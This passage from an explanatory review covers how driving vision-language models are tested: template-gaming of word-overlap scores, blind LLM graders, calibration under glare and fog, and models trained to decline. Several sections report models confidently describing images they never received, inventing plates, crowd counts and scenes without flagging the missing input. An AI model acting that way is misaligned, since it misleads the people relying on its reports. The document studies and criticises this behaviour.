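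Later test designers have tried to write questions that reveal less. Nguyen and colleagues refer to objects by descriptions, which Qwen3-VL-8B drafts from each object's type, appearance and rough position in the image. They keep a description only if it identifies a single object and does not reveal the answer. Rough position is still a cue, though a weaker one than coordinates given to four decimal places. *GeoDrive-Bench* never names the country in the question, and its wrong options include actions that would be correct in another country, such as turning right on red. General knowledge of driving is then not enough, because the model has to work out from signs, number plates and road markings which rules apply.

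### Scores that count shared words

Multiple-choice questions at least have a right option. For free-text answers, many driving test sets use formulas from research on translation and summarisation, which compare the model's answer with a reference answer word by word. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the answer, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer m words and the reference n words, the evenly weighted version of the score is

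ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Many of DriveLM's reference answers follow a template. One reads, "The action is to keep going at the same speed ..." A model could recommend the opposite by answering, "The action is to brake suddenly. The reason is that there is a safety issue, and the probability is high." Of this answer's 20 words, 17 appear in the same order in the 24-word reference, so it scores 2 × 17 / (20 + 24), or 0.77. Another model might correctly answer, "Maintain current speed, since the motorcycle and car behind are at a safe distance." This 14-word answer shares a sequence of only three words with the reference ("speed", "the", "and"), so it scores 2 × 3 / (14 + 24), or 0.16.

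In DriveBench, DriveLM-Agent, which learned the answer template in training, had the highest ROUGE-L on open-ended questions, at about 0.55. Other models' answers clustered around 0.2, and a language-model grader gave answers with that score widely varying marks. On prediction questions, the same grader put DriveLM-Agent behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, although GPT-4o had one of the lowest ROUGE-L scores because it wrote longer answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of what DriveLM-Agent gained from its training was the answer template. A model can reproduce a template without camera input, so a high score on a word-overlap measure like ROUGE-L is poor evidence that the model used that input.

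### Language models as graders

A language model can recognise that "maintain current speed" and "keep going at the same speed" mean the same thing, so it grades answers better than a count of matching words does. But GPT-3.5-turbo, the grader in DriveBench, receives only text, so it compares the answer with a reference answer and cannot check either against the image.

Its marks also depend on how much text it gets. In one example, the question asks what the car could do because of an object in the back camera, and the reference answer is to keep going at the same speed. GPT-4o answered that a large truck was turning and partly blocking the road, and advised slowing down or stopping. Xie and colleagues had the grader mark this answer with increasing amounts of information:

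- With the rubric, the reference and the answer, it gave 86 out of 100.
- With the question added, it gave 65.
- With a description of the object added as well, it gave 60.

The question reveals that the object is behind the car, so a blocked road ahead is implausible and a lower mark makes sense. The answer recommended the wrong action, but the grader with the most information still gave it 20 of the 40 points for predicting the right one. The mark for conciseness and clarity fell from 8 to 5, though the text had not changed. The scores on the separate criteria probably all reflect one overall impression.

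A lower mark is not always more accurate, either. Another GPT-4o answer recommended the right action. It got 92 when the grader had a one-line instruction to compare it with the reference, and 73 when the grader had the detailed rubric and the scene description.

The water-splash example shows how this affects answers made with little visual information. The question asks for the important objects in the scene, and the photographs simulate water on the lens. The reference answer lists two black SUVs, a black sedan, a person on a bicycle and a red light. GPT-4o listed vehicles, traffic signals and a wet road. Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians, and LLaVA-NeXT gave a similar list plus the ego vehicle. DriveLM-Agent listed four cars by colour and position. The grader marked the four answers as follows.

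| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-NeXT | DriveLM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alignment (20) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Motion precision (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving context (15) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Situational awareness (15) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Conciseness and clarity (20) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Grammar (10) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total (100) | 60 | 60 | 58 | 40 |

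The rubric has no criterion for whether the listed objects are there. It covers open-ended questions in general, and most of it concerns the car's next action, which this question does not ask about. Under the rubric, an answer that predicts no action should get zero for action alignment, but the grader gave three lists of objects 15 points each on that criterion. Another 23 to 25 points of each total are for clarity and grammar. An answer could earn most of its mark here with no information about the scene.

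According to Xie and colleagues, the traffic lights were not visible through the water, but the grader had some basis for crediting them because the reference does contain a red light, as well as a cyclist. A generic list will often match the reference by luck, and a grader without the picture cannot tell whether the model saw the objects or guessed them. DriveLM-Agent's answer was specific enough that it could be marked wrong, and it got the lowest mark even though its black sedan ahead and black car behind match the reference.

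In a planning example, Qwen2-VL-72B scored higher without the photograph. The correct action was again to keep going at the same speed. With the photograph, the model mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping, and scored 43. With a black image instead, it guessed that the object was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object", recommended slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. Both recommended actions were wrong, but the first got 10 of the 40 points for the action and the second got 30.

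Giving the grader a scene description does not reliably solve this. In the multiple-choice example where the same model got 75 with and without the photograph, the grader's prompt included a description of the object. The grader commented that the model, in its black-image answer, identified the car's movement based on "the visual description of a gray car". It was crediting the model with information from the grader's own prompt. The model had never received that description, and its answer does not mention a car.

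### Marking the answer and the reasoning separately

One remedy is to score a model's choice separately from its explanation. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,650 choice questions about front-camera photographs from three datasets, covering objects, the overall scene and the driving decision. Two experienced drivers labelled each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. Models write their reasoning and final answer in separate fields, and only the final answer is scored, so fluent prose cannot raise the score.

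Tang and colleagues then checked the models' reasoning for nine types of error, such as overlooking a turn signal or inventing an object. The most common in the two Qwen models they analysed were faulty logic, overlooked visual cues and invented content. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning, and scoring only the final answer does not detect this.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to label reasoning in bulk receives the image as well as the question, the correct answer and the tested model's output. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, the grader in DriveBench, it can in principle detect that an object is not in the picture. On outputs held back from training, its labels exactly matched the reference labels 65% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. That accuracy may be enough to compare models, but it is too low to judge a single explanation.

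Tang and colleagues also built 60 pairs of pictures that look nearly alike. A model that got half of the single pictures right would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs if its errors were unrelated. Almost every model did worse than this calculation predicts. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on superficial features that both pictures share. Such pairs are also good for detecting default answers, because a model that gives the same answer twice cannot get both right when the two pictures call for different actions.

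The choice format still allows guessing, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it "may induce answer priors". GPT-4.1 had the best average score, 64.8%, but their main results include no run without the images, so a reader cannot tell how much of that score the model could have achieved from the options alone.

*Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) has the model return an answer, a short rationale, the visible evidence and its confidence as separate items. It also lets the model choose "insufficient evidence", so that declining can be told apart from a malformed answer. In one condition, the model receives only the camera view that people marked as containing the evidence, so a failure there cannot come from looking at the wrong camera. Nguyen and colleagues count cases where the model answers on weak evidence separately from cases where it declines despite sufficient evidence, which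 the DriveBench results did not do.

### Scores without the image

The simplest safeguard is to run the whole test without the picture and print the result beside the normal score. Yang and colleagues come close to this in *CoVLM-Bench* by withholding or replacing the roadside picture. On 2,861 questions per condition, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.1% with the correct pair of pictures, 17.8% with the roadside picture missing or blank (whichever gave the higher score), and 17.5% with a roadside picture from a different scene. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.4%, 24.4% and 21.6% in the same conditions, so the roadside picture gave it no measurable benefit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored a similar 24.7% with the correct pair but lost five points when the roadside picture was missing, a difference between the two models that their normal scores would not show.

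After fine-tuning on the test set's training questions, Qwen3-VL-8B rose to 39.6% with the correct pair and fell to 14.2% with the roadside picture missing or blank. Its gain therefore came from the roadside picture, unlike most of DriveLM-Agent's gain in ROUGE-L. The controls appear to change only the roadside picture and leave the car's own camera in place, so they do not show what a model would score with no picture. Qwen3-VL-32B also helped draft the annotations, although Yang and colleagues computed the scored answers from recorded positions and movements.

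A no-image score can also mislead when the questions are faulty. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* criticises existing driving test sets because many of their reference answers cannot be inferred from the visual input alone. On such questions, a model that uses its cameras well may do no better than one that guesses, so its scores with and without images will be close. The test also needs a score from people who see the same images, to show whether the fault lies in the questions or the model.

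## Confidence under degraded images: a 2026 study of five models

A model's wrong answers would matter less if it reliably signaled which answers to distrust, because the car could then slow down, rely on another sensor or call a human operator. Measuring accuracy, with or without the image, does not show whether a model gives such a signal.

"Confident" can describe wording, as when a model writes "the object is going ahead" without a qualification. Xie and colleagues studied this kind of confidence and found that models seldom mentioned damage to a picture unless asked. "Confident" can also refer to the probability the model assigns to its answer, which software can compute from the next-word probabilities but the text doesn't show. A model may write the same sentence whether "going ahead" had a probability of 95%, or 40% with two other options at 30% each.

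*Calibration* is how closely this probability matches how often the model is right. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study by Manasa Mariam Mammen and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, Mercedes-Benz and the University of Massachusetts, measures how degraded images affect calibration.

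### Four measures

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the two within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. The figures below are multiplied by 100, so an ECE of 20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

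The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. With scores multiplied by 100, a model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would score 25, whatever its accuracy.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. A model that assigned 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 50, because its confidence would be correct on average but wouldn't help in deciding which answers to distrust.

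AUROC needs an uncertainty score to rank the answers by. A common choice is entropy (H), which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) showed in *VAUQ* that entropy works badly when the language prior is strong. They used pairs of pictures that share a question, where one picture fits common knowledge and the other contradicts it. On the contradicting pictures, entropy was about 41% worse at separating LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones. The question's wording led the model to expect a certain answer, so entropy stayed low even when the picture showed something else.

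Their alternative, *vision-aware uncertainty quantification* (VAUQ), checks whether the low entropy depends on the picture. The software first finds the image patches that the model weighted most heavily while writing its answer, using its attention weights. It removes those patches and computes the entropy again:

score = H(full picture) − α × [H(masked picture) − H(full picture)].

Mammen and colleagues set α to 2, which makes the score 3H(full) − 2H(masked). Suppose two answers each have an entropy of 0.2 with the full picture. Masking leaves the first answer's entropy at 0.2, so its score is 0.2. Masking raises the second answer's entropy to 0.9, so its score is −1.2. VAUQ ranks the second answer as much safer because its certainty depended on the picture.

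VAUQ beat eight other methods in 14 of the 16 model-dataset combinations that Park and colleagues tested, none of which involved driving. Its AUROC ranged from 64 to 89, so even at its best it misranked many answers. A low AUROC in a driving test can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the image well or that VAUQ works poorly for that model.

### The models, the questions and the damage

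Mammen and colleagues chose models with at most 10 billion parameters because a car has limited computing power and little time to respond. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models, while DriveFusionQA-4B is fine-tuned for questions about driving. The researchers used Alpamayo-1.5-10B, NVIDIA's driving VLA, through its text interface, so they tested its answers to questions but not its driving paths.

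The questions come from four sets:

- DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, with two to four options. The study used 1,000.
- NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 open questions about nuScenes pictures, for example whether something is present, how many there are and what state it is in. GPT-4 judged whether differently worded answers were right.
- STRIDE-QA Bench asks for numbers, and the study used 1,000 of its questions. A distance counts as right within 25% of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees.
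- Open Spatial Reasoning (OSR) has only 50 questions, on judging three-dimensional layout from a single camera.

The researchers made four damaged versions of each picture. Glare adds a bright spot at a random place, and at the strongest setting the spot is pure white out to about 270 pixels from its centre. This is closer to a low sun than DriveBench's brightness corruption is. Fog blends in patchy haze at 40% to 80% opacity. Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels. Lens occlusion heavily blurs two to four elliptical areas, which is milder than mud on the lens because some colour and brightness survive.

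### Glare on the nuScenes questions

Glare did the most harm, and NuScenes-QA-mini shows it best.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
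| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 51.7 | 55.2 |

With glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell 12.6 points, from 42.1% to 29.5%, or about 141 fewer correct answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence was 91.6% (42.1 + 49.5) with clean images and 92.9% (29.5 + 63.4) with glare, so it barely changed as accuracy fell.

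The assumption of overconfidence throughout is plausible, and the Brier scores support it. A model that assigned 91.6% confidence to every answer and was right 42.1% of the time would have a Brier score of 48.9, and the measured score was 47.5. The same calculation for glare gives 61.0, and the measured score was 60.0.

By the same calculation, average confidence changed by less than four points under glare for every model in the table. A rule that slowed a car whenever Qwen3.5-9B's confidence fell below 80% would seldom apply with clean images, and would apply no more often when a white disc covered part of the frame.

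Fog, motion blur and lens occlusion lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these questions by between 0.6 and 1.5 points, which is within sampling error for a set of this size. But its AUROC fell by about five points under fog and motion blur, so the score became worse at flagging wrong answers, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### When accuracy and confidence move apart

On DrivingVQA, degrading the images hardly affected accuracy. The largest loss was 2.2 points, when fog took LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 53.8% to 51.6%, which is within the margin of error of about three points for 1,000 questions. A driving theory question often depends on a rule, so a model may need little from the photograph to choose an option. The confidence measures were poor even with clean images. In every condition, AUROC lay between 49 and 57, and all five models had Brier scores above 26, worse than the 25 they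 would have scored by assigning 50% to every answer.

On NuScenes-QA-mini, DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy rose by one to two and a half points under each kind of damage, and its ECE fell. But its AUROC worsened from 61.6 to between 54.9 and 59.7, and its Brier score worsened under all four kinds of damage. The accuracy gains are small enough to be noise, and the ECE fell mainly because average confidence, by the sum above, stayed close to 59% while accuracy rose slightly. Alpamayo-1.5-10B showed the opposite pattern under lens occlusion, with accuracy falling from 50.0% to 43.6% and AUROC rising from 51.7 to 60.5.

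The other two sets add less. Accuracy on STRIDE-QA Bench was below 20% in every condition, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an AUROC of 33.6 there with clean images, so VAUQ usually ranked the model's wrong answers as safer than its right ones. Each OSR question is worth two points, so Qwen3.5-9B's eight-point gain under glare amounts to four questions. Alpamayo-1.5-10B's OSR percentages match counts out of 44 to 47 questions rather than 50, so the scoring apparently left out three to six of its responses in each condition, some of which may have been refusals.

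### Whether the models used the damaged pictures

Mammen and colleagues contrast their results with DriveBench and the Unstructured Scene Benchmark, in which models gave plausible answers from degraded images. They conclude that models can still make some use of a damaged image, citing above-chance AUROC values for Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B under several kinds of damage. This evidence is weak because VAUQ includes plain entropy, which can separate right from wrong answers without using the image, for instance when the wording makes some questions easy.

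The accuracy figures are better evidence that Qwen3.5-9B used the images. It answered 141 fewer questions correctly under glare, which would be very unlikely if it had ignored the images. Its accuracy in fog was still 40.6%, so it presumably got a good deal of information from the foggy images.

How much the foggy pictures helped the model is unknown, because the researchers did not test it with black images. If the model could score 40% from the wording alone, its 40.6% in fog would not show that it used the pictures. The glare result suggests that it would score lower from the wording alone, perhaps 30%, so about 11 points would have come from the foggy pictures. This estimate is wrong if glare made the model's answers worse than a black frame would.

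The disagreement with Xie and colleagues is also smaller than it appears, because several of their models seemed to use the pictures too. The studies differ mostly in how much of the picture the researchers removed.

### Highlighting the evidence

If a damaged picture still holds useful information, a model might do better with help finding it. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined VLMs' attention weights layer by layer on pictures where people had marked the region that holds the answer. The deeper layers gave that region more weight than the rest of the picture, even when the final answer was wrong. So the model had often located the evidence but failed to use it.

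Their remedy, *Visual Evidence Augmentation* (VEA), needs no training:

1. With about 100 marked examples, pick the tenth of the layers whose attention best matches the marked regions. A developer does this once per model.
2. For a new question, average the attention of those layers over the image patches.
3. Replace isolated spikes with the average of their neighbours, and smooth the result into a soft mask.
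4. Darken the picture where attention is low, by up to half at the standard setting, and have the model answer from the altered picture.

Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. The tasks were reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, where the answer usually sits in one small region. VEA only dims the rest of the picture, so it cannot restore anything that glare has wiped out.

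Mammen and colleagues applied VEA to their five models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over the four kinds of damage.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.4 | +1.5 | +6.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.3 | −2.4 | +2.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +7.4 | +5.9 | −2.0 |

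For Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini, VEA recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points lost to glare. Alpamayo-1.5-10B gained most on two sets and lost on the third, STRIDE-QA Bench. The researchers attribute this loss to VEA highlighting places in a picture without adding information about motion, which STRIDE-QA Bench requires. But Qwen3.5-9B gained more on STRIDE-QA Bench than on either other set, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

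Two of the paper's settings make the gains harder to interpret. The researchers limited answers to 128 tokens in the ordinary DrivingVQA run and to 512 in the run with VEA, so some of the improvement on that set may come from longer answers. Alpamayo-1.5-10B also used a separate implementation of VEA, which took its mask from layers 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36. Liu and colleagues found that early layers attend mostly to the question and have no clear focus within the picture, so a mask from those layers should highlight little. Yet this model gained the most on two of the three larger sets.

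On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo-1.5-10B's accuracy rose by about seven points with VEA, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen by more than seven points. VEA also delays the answer, because the software has to extract the attention first. The delay was usually less than a second but reached about 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres.

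### Rough roads and real weather

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)*, widened the range of image damage to 20 kinds, covering light, weather, sensor faults and blocked views, and applied all of them to every scene. The scenes are less orderly than those in most driving test sets. Seven open models received six camera views and the vehicle's state. Each question has a fixed set of choices and also asks for a short free-text answer in a set format. The study scores the choices by exact match and uses a language model to grade the text on several criteria, including faithfulness to the image.

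The final score gives more weight to the questions that experts ranked as important, which favours planning. This weighting reflects what matters in driving, but in DriveBench, black images lowered the models' scores least on planning. Supplying the vehicle's state also gives a model information it can use to answer when the cameras fail. The final score may therefore understate how much degraded images impair the model's perception of the road.

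Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real winter weather in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*. They collected 509 dashcam-style clips, with or without snow and with or without a hazardous event, and people annotated each one. The models recognised winter weather with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, but accidents with an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.79. If the clips divide about evenly between accidents and non-accidents, 0.51 is about chance. Accidents may be harder to recognise because they can take up a small part of the frame for a second or two, while snow covers all of it. The models generally gave better descriptions at five frames per second than at one.

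*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by asking models what each sensor can see. It uses K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings from real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow, and turns the lidar and radar readings into overhead images that a VLM can take as input. One group of questions asks whether a given sensor can observe a given object fully, partly or not at all. Another asks what the car should do when visibility drops.

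The models were poor at judging what was visible. Guessing among the three possible levels would give about 33%. GPT-5 scored 43.6% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 54.5%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 13.5% and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 12.2%. Alpamayo-1.5 was not designed to read radar drawings, but it also scored only 26.7% on the camera questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro helped to write and refine the questions before people checked them, which may have helped its score.

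On the questions about the cautious fallback, 12 of the 15 existing models scored above 90%. Yan and colleagues read this as a paradox, in which models recognise that they should be careful without understanding what is risky. A simpler explanation is that the careful option is nearly always correct, so a model that always picks it would score close to 100%, just as always answering "going ahead" scored over 90% on DriveLM's perception questions. Qwen3-VL-8B and Alpamayo-1.5 were the two worst at judging what a sensor could see, yet they picked the right fallback 99.5% and 99.6% of the time, so their caution is unlikely to come from assessing visibility. ReasonDrive, a driving model that did well on the spatial questions, chose the right fallback only 49.5% of the time. Adding sensors made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 93.8% on the fallback questions with the camera alone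 and 94.7% with all three sensors. Running the models on black pictures would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such run.

The results by weather also don't match the paper's summary that most models judge observability best in normal weather. Seven of the 11 existing models score best in rain, sleet, snow or fog. Two of the other four, Perception-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, have identical figures in all five weather columns, which is probably a copying error.

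Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on normal weather, then used reinforcement learning on bad weather, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy at judging what a sensor can see rose from 41.3% to 66.3%, so a model of this size can learn this skill, at least on drives from the same dataset.

### Shuffling the answer options

ECE and VAUQ require access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide. Repeating a question is a cruder test of confidence that works on any model. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a road picture with a four-option question over several rounds, changing only the order of the options. They counted an answer as right only if the model chose correctly every time.

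Every model was less accurate over all rounds than in a single round. GPT-4o fell from 76.2% to 66.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 79.1% to 69.1%, and CogVLM, an older open model, from 53.1% to 29.3%.

Chang and colleagues attribute most of the fall to guessing, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy in one round is then k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4o's one-round accuracy of 76.2% gives a k of about 0.68. Few guesses are right in every round, so its accuracy over several rounds should drop to about 68%, close to the observed 66.1%. For CogVLM, k is about 0.37, but its observed accuracy is 29.3%, well below the predicted 37%. Guessing explains roughly two thirds of CogVLM's fall, and the rest presumably comes from sensitivity to the order of the options.

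By this estimate, GPT-4o was guessing on nearly a third of the questions, and the chosen option alone does not show whether an answer was a guess. Asking again with the options in a different order exposes many of the guesses and takes only a few more runs, but it cannot detect a fixed default answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to every perception question in DriveBench, so it would have passed this test on all of them, whether the image was black or clean.

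## Why models describe images they never received, and how they can be trained to decline

A direct way to find answers that do not depend on an image is to ask about an image the model never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with commercial models in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, crowds and satellite views, and submitted each one as plain text without saying that the image was missing. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt.

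Every model, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images it never received) more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with suitable anatomical detail.

Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common prompt instruction, raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Mentioning an attachment also raised the rates sharply, even in the consumer versions of the models, which otherwise detected missing pictures more often. Software that assembles prompts for a car could easily have the same effect, because a fixed template mentions the camera images whether or not the cameras work.

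In a mirage, the model invents the whole scene, whereas the more familiar kind of hallucination adds a false detail to a real picture, such as a cyclist on an empty pavement. Comparing the description with the picture can expose the false cyclist, but everything written in a mirage may happen to be true. "A car is in the lane ahead" is correct on many roads. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without the picture, so reading the text does not reveal whether the model had one. Their methods include no blind test with readers, but the examples are convincing, and the DriveBench answers about black frames read much the same way.

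Models can also score well when they answer from mirages. On six standard test sets, four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the pictures, although guessing on multiple-choice questions accounts for some of that. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses more of the hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had a picture. If so, no-image tests that disclose the missing picture, such as the one in *GeoDrive-Bench*, understate how much a model can score from text.

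### What the training loss rewards

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute mirages to how developers train these models. They argue this by comparing the lowest training loss a model can reach by using the image with the lowest it can reach by ignoring it.

For any given information, a model gets the lowest average loss by assigning each answer its true probability. The best image-reading model therefore has a loss of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q and the image V are known. The best image-ignoring model has a loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is

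H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the *conditional mutual information* between answer and image. It measures how much the image adds once the question is known. When it is small, a model that never looks at the picture trains almost as well as one that does.

Driving data make this quantity small. Suppose a steering question has four options, and "going straight" is correct 78.6% of the time, its share of DriveLM's steering labels. If the other three options split the rest equally, each is correct about 7.1% of the time, and the uncertainty before seeing the image is

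−0.786 log₂ 0.786 − 3 × 0.0713 log₂ 0.0713 ≈ 0.27 + 0.82 = 1.09 bits.

With four equally likely options, the entropy would be 2 bits. Here the image can lower the loss by at most 1.09 bits, and only if it determines the answer every time. A still photograph often cannot show whether a car is about to turn, so the real gain would be smaller.

About a fifth of the examples, those where the answer is not "going straight", account for three quarters of that possible gain. A model that ignores the image but has learned how often each answer occurs has a loss of only 0.35 bits when the answer is "going straight", and 3.81 bits when it is one of the others. Adding more drives with the same mix of answers would not change this, whereas making the answers equally common would nearly double the maximum gain.

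More text in the prompt can further limit how much an image improves accuracy. *GeoDrive-Bench* added the relevant traffic rules to its questions. Without any image, the rules raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 45.5% to 66.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 47.2% to 64.6%. With the rules, a blurred picture added only 4 points for Gemma 3, down from 11, but it still added about 10 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often models could answer their test questions, none of which concern driving, from text alone. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial and open models answered correctly without the image. This figure overstates how often text was enough, because guesses can also be correct. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was right 61% of the time, but with five models guessing at random, that share would be about 70%. On open-ended questions, where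 guessing rarely works, the share was 17.5%.

The equation shows that ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly, but it doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores the image. Using the image still gives a lower loss as long as it adds information about the answer. To explain why training could still produce such a model, Ahmed and colleagues hypothesise that the language part is already well trained before it sees any images, so it quickly predicts most answers and leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

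### What training never shows

The small gap in the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because a model can read images well and still answer when there is no image. Another part of the explanation is that every training example pairs a question with a picture that the question is about, so the loss doesn't measure what the model does with a black frame or an unrelated picture. Two models that behave identically on the training pictures have the same loss, even if one declines to answer about a black frame and the other describes a busy junction.

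The model still has to produce some probabilities for that input. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging its answers over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where p̂(v | q) is the model's learned expectation of which picture v goes with question q. If one kind of picture is much more likely than the others, the result is close to the answer for that typical picture.

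This would explain why mirages differ by subject. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from non-existent medical images leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. People tend to ask about medical images that show something wrong. Driving recordings mostly show uneventful traffic, so the typical image accompanying a driving question would show a car going ahead. Mirages would therefore tend to raise false alarms in medicine and miss hazards in driving.

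The averaging step is an assumption, and some of the driving results do not fit it. If it held, a model would fall back on its usual answer whenever the image contained no information. DriveLM-Agent did so when its encoder output was set to zero, but it lost much of its accuracy when the pixels were set to zero instead.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether ten models would report incomplete input when asked, on four tasks that included driving questions. For the driving questions, they split a car's six camera views into two sets of three, only one of which contained the view with the answer. The prompt named the withheld cameras. Each model answered from three views, said whether those were enough, and predicted what it would answer with all six. The researchers then supplied all six.

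Models changed their driving answers at a median rate of 28.7%, but the median rate at which they predicted a change was no higher than 9.6% on any task. There were only 55 driving questions, so 28.7% is about 16 of them, and the prompts for the two answers were worded differently, which may have caused some of the changes. Still, models changed their answers more often than they predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answer changed. A system that relied on the model to request a missing view would seldom receive the request.

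### Training on blank and wrong images

If models answer without evidence because their training data has no examples of missing evidence, developers can add such examples. Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, has two steps.

The contrast step adjusts only the projection layer that passes image vectors to the language model. It takes a question and five candidate pictures, one of them correct, and trains the layer to make the correct picture's representation the most similar to the question's.

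In the refusal step, each training question appears four times:

- with its own picture, where the target is the correct answer;
- with a black picture, where the target states that the image is blank;
- with a wrong picture of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray;
- with an unrelated picture, such as a document in place of an X-ray.

For both kinds of wrong picture, the target answer is that the image does not show what the question asks about. The 3,000 questions yield 12,000 examples, which are used to train a small set of weights added to the language model.

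The test used 1,000 other questions in the same four versions, and a GPT-5.5 judge that received a caption of the picture the model had been given. Ahmed and colleagues trained 15 versions of ten base models, some of them several times from different random seeds. The models answered as if the image were valid on 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong pictures before training, and on 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Larger models made this error less often before training (the rate for Qwen2.5-VL was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion), but size alone did not solve the problem.

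The judge somewhat overcounted mirages. On a sample labelled by people, the mirage rate was 39.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.8% for the trained version, compared with the judge's 44.8% and 13.9%. The drop is about as large by either measure.

The most useful experiment for understanding the cause retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different subsets of the examples. All figures are percentages of 500 questions.

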